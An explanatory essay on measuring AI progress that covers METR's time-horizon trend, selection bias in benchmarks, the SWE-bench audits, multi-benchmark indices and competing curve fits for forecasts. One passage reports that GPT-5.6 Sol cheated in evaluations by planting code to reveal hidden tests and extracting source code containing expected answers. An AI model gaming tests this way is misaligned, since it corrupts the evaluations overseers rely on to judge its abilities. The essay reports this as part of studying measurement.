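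When true ability is rising, the record sits slightly above it, but the slope is still right as long as that gap stays the same. The gap widens if measurements get noisier, and METR's have. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 covers an elevenfold range, compared with a fourfold range for a factor of two each way. With the wider range, the best of ten equally able models would sit 1.4 doublings above their true ability instead of 0.8. The difference of 0.6 is an upper estimate, because METR's errors partly cancel when it compares models. But it falls at the recent end of the chart, where people look for signs of acceleration.

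### Fourteen tasks

Noise is worst where a chart depends on few tasks. During 2025 the best horizons rose from about one hour to about four. The LessWrong critic who called METR's trend nearly tautological counted only 14 tasks in that range in METR's suite at the time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of more than an hour. But it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled its fitted horizon down to 59 minutes. The critic counts about six of these longer tasks, most of them from hacking contests, and suspects that Anthropic was avoiding training on hacking at the time for safety reasons. If so, that decision lowered a number that people read as a general limit on the length of tasks the model can complete.

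A company could also lengthen its measured horizon by training on the subjects METR's tasks cover, without getting better at long tasks in general. Descriptions of the tasks are public, and most of the 14 were about cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, capabilities that developers sell and work hard to improve. The critic doesn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, and says ordinary commercial priorities would have the same effect.

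Fourteen tasks spread over two doublings of length make seven per doubling, so solving one more by luck should lengthen the horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. (This ignores the way METR weights related tasks.) That can change which company leads, but adding a whole doubling would take seven lucky tasks. The claim that progress sped up in 2025 depends on these 14 tasks much more than the trend since 2019, which doesn't depend on them at all.

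METR acknowledges the shortage of tasks longer than two hours in its January note. It also relays a warning from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, that it could be misjudging the acceleration if its estimates of human times for longer tasks are consistently too high or consistently too low. METR has since enlarged the suite from about 170 tasks to 228.

### Which tests people build and keep

Selection starts when designers decide which tests to build, before anyone picks a chart. A test on which every model will score zero for ten years can't help compare models, so designers aim for tasks that look hard but reachable. In its comparison of domains, METR suggests that people may choose to benchmark domains likely to see progress within months of publication, and that its own comparison would then contain only the faster-moving ones.

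The cost of scoring has the same effect. Designers prefer tasks that a program can score cheaply, and such tasks also make good training exercises, since a developer can let a model attempt them thousands of times and reinforce whatever scores well. According to METR's January note, a benchmark designer who wants automatically scored tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities has to come up with more realistic exercises than the companies have already built for training.

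At the other end of a benchmark's life, people stop using it. This happened in 2026 to SWE-bench Verified, a coding test made up of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and passes if its changes satisfy a set of hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then recommended that developers stop reporting it and move to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Frontier models' scores on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is more than five times as fast when measured in log-odds. Anyone who always follows the industry's currently recommended test will therefore seldom see a plateau.

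OpenAI had good reasons for dropping the old benchmark, though. It picked out 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the hidden tests call a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

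That 59.4% comes from a selected sample, because OpenAI examined only problems that a model had failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If those problems were impossible to pass, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models were already at 81%, so the plateau is weak evidence that they had stopped improving.

The audit also found an error in the opposite direction. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had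 considered almost impossible. Those problems make up 6% of the benchmark, as much as the whole gain of the previous six months.

If faulty tests make a problem impossible to pass, every model's score is lower, and progress looks slow as the best models approach the highest achievable score. Leaked answers raise scores, and make progress look fast if newer models were exposed to more of them than older ones. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it, but didn't estimate how much of the rise came from leaks.

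OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents with a human reviewer judged 27% of them broken, software engineers judged 34% broken, and OpenAI's overall estimate is 30%. Some tests were so lax that incomplete solutions passed, which the engineers named as the most common problem for 9% of the tasks.

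If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task but no broken ones scores 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore means passing at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through lax tests, good guesses or prior knowledge. OpenAI also looked for leaked answers in this benchmark and found fewer and milder cases than in the older one. Broken tasks make up only 30 points of the scale, so they can't explain the whole rise from 23% to 80%, but the exact speed of that rise isn't reliable.

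### What developers report

A company that launches a model chooses which scores to put in the announcement. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies published between 2014 and 2024 in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and found recurring complaints about gamed results and commercial pressure for record scores. To show how far companies go, they cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be hard for AI.

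Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, accepts that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. It runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, because both publish results even when a model does poorly. Independent scoring stops developers from choosing which results to report, but it doesn't correct for training aimed at the test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, aim their training at benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, those models are further behind the best closed ones than their scores suggest.

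### Fitting many benchmarks at once

If the trouble comes from picking one chart, the natural remedy is to average them all. In the invented example, the average of the ten published rates would be 1, give or take 0.2, while the fastest would be 2.1.

Real benchmarks are harder to average. A point on one isn't worth a point on another, most of them are informative for only a few years, and few models have taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. If model $m$ gets a fraction $s_{mj}$ of benchmark $j$ right, they assume that

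$$\ln\frac{s_{mj}}{1-s_{mj}} = \alpha_j\,(C_m - D_j)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The equation has the same form as METR's, but METR gets the difficulty from the time people need, while Ho and colleagues infer it from the scores.

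Suppose models A and B scored 50% and 95% on an old test, and B and C scored 50% and 88% on a new one. With $\alpha = 1$ for both tests, B is 2.9 units above A (the log-odds of 95%) and C is 2 units above B. C is therefore 4.9 units above A, though the two never took the same test. A chain of such overlaps can connect models released years apart.

The real calculation handles all overlaps at once. It uses 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program starts with every ability and difficulty at zero, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Because the scores determine only differences, Ho and colleagues set the zero point and the unit using one benchmark, a set of sentence puzzles called WinoGrande.

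The fit does not use release dates. When Ho and colleagues later plotted the abilities against those dates, the frontier rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, they repeated the fit 100 times, each time dropping some of the 38 at random. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The rise therefore doesn't come from one or two famous tests. Another random selection from the same collection would usually change the rate by less than a fifth.

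Ho and colleagues also checked for training and reporting that favour particular tests. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. Among benchmarks created since 2024, they compared nine optimized-for benchmarks with ten on which no developer had published a score. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group, equivalent to two or three months of progress. When they divided the benchmarks at random many times, a gap that large appeared 10% to 37% of the time, depending on which benchmark set the scale, so they found no significant evidence of gaming.

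This result is only partly reassuring, because a test with 19 benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect. It also can't detect training aimed at a whole field, since a model trained on coding problems will improve on coding tests whether or not the company reports them. Still, the gap it found is small compared with the trend. If all 0.12 units came from gaming that had built up over two years, gaming would account for 0.06 of the 0.55 units a year.

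The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data and a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in September 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the frontier had gained 14 points a year since then, about 70% of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year.

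The index provides little independent check on METR's doubling time. When Epoch AI launched it, five points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. But that conversion comes from comparing the index with METR's horizons, so it largely reproduces the growth that METR had already measured. The index can show that models rank similarly on METR's chart and on a much broader collection of tests. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Single benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%.

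### What an index can't correct

An index weights each subject by its number of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence without adding any questions. If designers publish ten mathematics tests for every test of some other skill, the index will mostly reflect progress in mathematics. Epoch AI also looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and those it runs itself must be easy to run. When a model has several scores under different settings, Ho and colleagues use the highest, which favours models that people have tested many times.

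A single overall score can also hide differences between skills. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicts, but worse on GeoBench, which tests working out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models do better on GeoBench than their overall ability predicts. If one skill improves more slowly than the rest, the overall score will barely reflect it.

The tasks that benchmarks leave out are a deeper problem. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful tasks and probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks it compared barely test the main skills of either.

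Dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal this. The invented field averages one doubling a year, but the true rate in its faster-growing half averages 1.4. If designers built tests only for that half, an index of 38 such tests would give 1.4, with an error of only about 0.1, and dropping a few of them would hardly change it. The index would pass the robustness check and still overstate the field's growth by 40%. Nobody knows how large the overstatement is in reality, because measuring it would require tests that don't exist.

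Selection can also distort the explanation of a trend. Forecasters want to know how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs, because the growth of training runs may slow. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, estimated each contribution from past models. It related each model's prediction error to its size, amount of training data and release date, and credited algorithms with the improvement over time that size and data didn't explain.

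Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that companies don't choose these amounts at random. They can test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data to use. Companies with the best algorithms may also have the largest datasets, in which case the calculation attributes to data some of the gains that came from algorithms and understates algorithmic progress. Or a company with better algorithms may not bother with more data because it is already ahead, and then the calculation overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

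A comparison with experiments suggests that the 2024 paper overstates the rate of algorithmic progress. The paper's estimate is the yearly improvement divided by a number for how much extra data helps. That number is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the paper. Dividing by the smaller number makes the estimated rate about nine times higher. Whitfill calls this comparison a first pass because the studies differ in many other ways, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of the models it covered.

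Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper avoids part of the problem by measuring the effect of computing power only among models with the same training recipe, three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, but the range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. This matters to anyone who extends the trend into a period when companies can no longer increase computing power as quickly, though it doesn't change how fast scores rose.

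### Choosing tests because models fail them

A sceptic can make all of these mistakes in reverse. In the invented example, the slowest of the ten benchmarks should show about −0.1 doublings a year, so AI would appear to have stalled or even got slightly worse at that kind of work, although the true rate on that benchmark is about half a doubling a year. A sceptic who quotes the apparent rate as proof of stagnation is using a figure as far from the field's average as the fastest benchmark's.

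Some tests exist because models do badly on them. METR notes that some visual puzzles were designed to be harder for AI than for people and may not represent valuable work. SimpleBench, one of the 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' fit, was introduced as a text benchmark on which ordinary people beat the best models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench as a game AI can't master. The benchmark uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience. Such a test can expose a real weakness, and one weakness is enough to refute a claim that AI can do everything people can. But the test doesn't show how common such weaknesses are or how long they last.

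As a model gets better at programming, a growing share of the problems it still fails will be faulty ones that no one could pass, which is why OpenAI found faults in most of the problems it audited. A list of things AI can't do therefore needs the same checking as a list of its successes, and so do reviews of the evidence. Eriksson and colleagues started from well-known critical papers, followed their citations, and kept only work that was mainly about the flaws of benchmarks. Their review is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

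Picking questions that models fail makes AI look weak at first, but it can make later progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a designer keeps only the 700 or so that it gets wrong. The model starts at 0% on the new test, but if it takes the test again, it will score about 30%, because many of its failures were bad luck. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the rebound would usually be smaller. Someone could still cite the first score as proof that AI can't do the task, or the second as a breakthrough, although the model hadn't changed.

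## Which curve, and over which years

A forecast based on a benchmark can fail because the trend bends, even if the benchmark has a sound scale and wasn't chosen for its steepness. The forecaster has to choose a curve and which years of data to fit it to, and both choices matter more the further ahead the forecast reaches.

### Four shapes that can look alike

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. A logistic curve starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the last. The hyperbola is the extreme case, because its doublings speed up so much that the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date.

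Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 very well ($R^2$ of at least 0.96), while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. A straight line from GPT-2's horizon of two seconds in February 2019 to o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would pass through 55 minutes in March 2022. But GPT-3.5, which METR dates to that month, solved 1% of the HCAST tasks, the shortest of which take about a minute.

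A logistic curve is much harder to rule out. With a ceiling $C$ and a growth rate $k$, it reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point $t_m$, where growth in hours per year stops speeding up and begins to slow:

$$H(t) = \frac{C}{1+e^{-k(t-t_m)}}$$

Its early part follows the exponential $E(t) = C\,e^{k(t-t_m)}$, and dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{H(t)}{E(t)} = 1 - \frac{H(t)}{C}$$

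At a tenth of its ceiling, the logistic curve is therefore only 10% below the exponential. At half its ceiling, which is its inflection point, it is a factor of two below, about the error METR has usually reported for a single model. This makes it hard to tell the two curves apart using measurements from before the inflection. But if the exponential doubles every four months, it is three times as high as the logistic curve four months after the inflection and five times as high after eight.

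The same equation shows why the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. If the latest model is 10% below the exponential, the ceiling is ten times its horizon. If it is 20% below, the ceiling is five times, and if it is exactly on the line, there is no ceiling.

### A plateau fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's own data supported a plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing. They called continued exponential growth plausible and didn't claim to have shown that AI was levelling off. They were disputing how confident people were that exponential growth would continue.

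They also offered a reason why a plateau might follow a run of apparently exponential growth. In their second model, a system's horizon $h$ is the product of two abilities, both of which depend on its release date $d$:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here $b$ is the ability of the base model, which comes from training on large amounts of text, and $r$ is the ability it gains from further training in step-by-step reasoning. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the size of each contribution. Both $b$ and $r$ are logistic curves, and $r$ is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection point for base ability is November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the one for reasoning is June 2026. The projected horizon stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. If this projection is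 right, only another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning could restore the earlier growth rate.

A theorem supports the general idea. Ge and colleagues multiply $k$ logistic curves whose inflections are evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection, the product grows like $e^{kx}$, where $x$ is time. The growth rate then falls by about 1 each time a curve levels off, and after the last inflection the product is nearly flat. With three curves, a doubling time of 4 months would lengthen to about 6, then 12, before growth nearly stopped.

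That curve bends downwards on a logarithmic chart, whereas METR's trend has become steeper since 2024. The fitted model can reproduce the steepening because its reasoning term switches on abruptly in September 2024. The theorem shows how a series of technologies can keep growth going for a while, but it leaves out that switch, so it doesn't predict the pattern in METR's data.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

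A fitting program minimizes the total squared error, so the curve it produces depends on the scale on which the errors are measured. Ge and colleagues fitted their single logistic curve to the horizons, while METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons.

If a curve overestimates GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 162 minutes by 20%, the error is 32 minutes and its square is about 1,050. If it overestimates GPT-2's horizon of two seconds a hundredfold, the error is a little over three minutes and its square is 11. Measured in doublings, the squared error is 0.07 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 44 for GPT-2. The models before mid-2024, none of which had a horizon much above ten minutes, therefore have almost no effect on a fit in minutes.

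Measured in minutes, the logistic curve fits far better than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for the exponential, so it typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair, because each curve was fitted to minimise a different quantity, their models have more adjustable parameters, and they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

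Logarithms suit these data better than minutes, because METR's errors are proportional. An error of a factor of two is about a second for GPT-2 but more than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a fit in minutes gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest errors. A forecaster who thinks recent models are the best guide to the future can instead fit a logarithmic trend to recent years.

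METR rejects logistic fits in general because it has seen no sign that the horizon's growth is slowing, and because small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings. The first reason is weaker than it looks, since a logistic curve shows almost no slowing until it nears its inflection point. The second applies to any attempt to predict when a plateau will come, including attempts to show that it is far away.

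### The ceiling that later models passed

Newer models provide a better test. The logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which falls in June 2025. On the task suite of the time, METR estimated 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve is usually within about five minutes of METR's estimates, so it must pass close to 100 minutes in June. Its ceiling is therefore about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

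One model had probably passed that level already. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The lower end of its interval was 1 hour 49 minutes, so this result alone couldn't have refuted the curve, but adding it to the preprint's 15 models would have raised the ceiling.

Claude Opus 4.6's result did refute it. METR's estimate for the model is 11 hours 59 minutes, and even the lower bound of the interval, about 5 hours, is well above the ceiling. The change of task suite doesn't explain this, because it raised no model's estimate by more than 55%, and an increase of that size would lift the ceiling to about 5 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, is at least 16 hours.

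The two-component model survives this test because it allowed rapid growth until the middle of 2026. Its account of base ability has since received mixed support. OpenAI has published measurements of how badly its base models predict unseen text, before any training in reasoning. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, this measure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits the claim that base ability had stalled. But it improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspects that this pattern comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. If the pattern is real, base ability paused without reaching a ceiling, and a logistic curve fitted during the pause would have wrongly predicted one.

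### Where the trend starts

The choice of years can matter as much as the choice of curve. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting years, using both its original suite and the enlarged one. The last column below shows when each rate would bring Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes on the enlarged suite to 167 hours, a month of full-time work.

| Models since | Original suite (170 tasks) | Enlarged suite (228 tasks) | One-month horizon at the second rate |
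|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The same measurements, extended by the same method, give dates almost 18 months apart.

The enlarged suite made recent progress look faster because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The figure for the whole period hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

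Each starting year can be defended. The longest window is the least sensitive to any one model, but it averages over several ways of building AI. The shortest may capture the effect of reasoning training, but it contains few models, and analysts chose its 2024 start after seeing the chart steepen there. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed the steeper slope in 2025, but they put low confidence in it because it depended on seven frontier models. They suggested that agency training, which teaches models to carry out long sequences of actions, might have provided a one-off boost.

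Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than the choice of years does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the time each task takes. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%, although a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make the doubling time wrong too.

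### A bend or a jump

A possible second acceleration raises the same problem. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic with access to its internal data, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate runs from 1.3 to 3. METR also warns that the index covers work that is easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

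Much of the evidence comes from models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that with only the released models, one can argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) The unreleased models rule out a jump with no change in pace afterward. But dprkay (2026) replotted the points in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

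A jump makes every later date in a forecast earlier by a fixed amount, while a steeper slope makes later dates earlier by a growing amount. Neither is evidence of a hyperbola, because a single change of slope gives one exponential followed by a faster one. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't test the alternatives properly.

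### The top of METR's scale

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, but only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even this enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

The tasks give little information about models at the top of the range. For example, with 31 tasks of eight hours each and the length slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass about 20 tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon about 24. Doubling the horizon adds only about four passes, and a different selection of tasks could easily reverse the two models' order. This is why METR warns about measurements above 16 hours.

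Small decisions in the analysis also begin to matter. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves. The fitted curves were therefore too flat, which made strong models' horizons too long and weak models' too short. According to METR, the correction shortened recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Horizons doubled roughly six times between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5, so the mistake had made the recent doubling time appear roughly 5% shorter.

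The choice of tasks has a larger effect. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR counts only the tasks it has kept private. Most of the difference comes from a few public research-engineering problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

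Using only the private tasks changes the horizons of most other models by just 5% to 10%. On the whole suite, the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 imply a doubling time of about two months, which looks like a dramatic acceleration. On the private tasks alone, the doubling time is about four and a half months, which looks like the trend since 2023.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June, added a different difficulty. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some attempts it planted code in its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted the source code containing the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

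| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this may understate what the model could have done honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The highest and lowest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, or more than 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

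Ge and colleagues' second model predicted a slowdown just when horizon measurements could no longer confirm or refute one. Kinniment and colleagues also note, in the full title of their November update, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's account of the findings, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, which counts against a plateau on tasks that a program can check.

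### When doublings speed up

Some forecasters expect the curve to bend upwards, and Kwa and colleagues give the main argument. An AI that could complete every task human experts can, however long, at least half the time would have an infinite horizon, because no task length would bring its success rate below 50%. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must go from a finite number to infinity in a finite time, which no exponential does. Kwa and colleagues also expect AI to speed up AI research once horizons reach tens of hours.

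The argument establishes the curve's shape only if such a system arrives, and it leaves open when the curve starts to bend upward, which matters a lot. In an invented example, the horizon starts at 12 hours and the first doubling takes four months. After fourteen doublings, it reaches about a century of full-time work.

| Each doubling takes | Six doublings | Fourteen doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 19 months | 31 months |
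| The same time | 24 months | 56 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 31 months | 112 months |

METR has measured about six doublings between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic chart, a straight line from the start to the end of those doublings differs from either bending curve by less than 40% at the midpoint. That difference is smaller than the usual error on one model, but after fourteen doublings the forecasts are almost seven years apart.

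The forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, includes a parameter for this effect called the doubling difficulty growth factor. In METR's January commentary, a co-author of METR's original paper notes that changing this parameter can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. He accepts the argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, but says there is little data on how much faster, so the forecast date depends largely on a judgement that can't be read off the chart.

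### How forecasts made in advance have done

METR's seven-month doubling trend predicted horizons well at first. Extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, it implied a horizon of about 2 hours 27 minutes that November. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that month, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

Three months later the same line was far too low. It implied a little over three hours for February 2026, below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Kwa and colleagues had also reported a steeper trend based on 2024 models, with a doubling time of 143 days, which would have given just over five hours, close to the bottom of the interval. Their headline forecast, a one-month horizon around mid-2029, can't be checked yet, but it now looks too late for the kind of task METR measures.

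In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By May, Mythos Preview had passed her 20th percentile with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The old suite can't show whether any model has passed 40 hours.

The *AI 2027* scenario made the opposite mistake, at least at first. A commenter in a LessWrong thread, tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), pointed out that its faster-than-exponential line reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. Even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. Another commenter noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%. The scenario has been too cautious on a different measure, since by thezvi's reckoning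 the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic arrived several months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted.

That doubling also surprised people who follow the field closely. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and the top of his range only just reaches the bottom of METR's. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

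Most of these forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but they concern benchmarks or well-defined tasks. Naam argues that the gap between such forecasts and AI's performance in real research is growing. Figures from OpenAI allow a rough check of this claim. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October.

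The horizon for this work therefore doubled about every five months, almost as fast as on METR's suite, but it was still several times shorter than the horizons METR had measured. Naam's claim that growth is falling behind the forecasts concerns 80% success, where OpenAI's figures rose much more slowly between June and October. Two task lengths and two dates are too few to show which rate will last.

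## From software tasks to other computer work

Even if the software trend lasts, it may be a poor guide to AI progress on other kinds of work. Other computer work is a natural place to check, because models can attempt it without a body and researchers have already tested them on much of it.

### Whose tasks and whose time

In their critique of METR's chart, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks and the caution of its technical paper, but they think the chart's vertical axis makes little sense. The time people need to count the words in a passage depends mostly on how long the passage is, so "counting words" has no fixed duration. METR put GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. Marcus and Davis think one reasonable collection of word-counting and question-answering tasks would have put it at 30 seconds, and a different one at 20 minutes.

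Those two figures are 5.3 doublings apart, or three years of progress at a seven-month doubling time. Chess is a more extreme case. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) relays a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that would have given chess programs horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, though it depends on a speculative conversion of chess ratings into time.

Kwa and colleagues agree that a horizon is always relative to a set of tasks, so they trust the slope more than the horizon itself. The objection defeats a claim such as "AI can now do one-hour tasks", but it changes the doubling time only if later models improved more on some tasks than on others. Marcus and Davis suspect that later models did, since developers have probably created a lot of extra training data for software, where they can check answers directly. They think progress may look quite different on tasks where developers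 can't check answers this way.

Witkin concentrates on the people METR timed, whom it found mainly through its employees' professional contacts. METR got about three successful timings per HCAST task. It paid people $50 to $100 an hour, which rewards working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Witkin also identified 35 of the task families METR used and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 were public tasks without public solutions.

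People often reply to Witkin that these faults inflate every horizon by the same factor and so don't change the slope. He answers that the factor may vary with task length. If specialists are no faster than METR's contractors on short tasks but much faster on long ones, the long tasks are shorter than METR thinks, and the true doubling time is longer.

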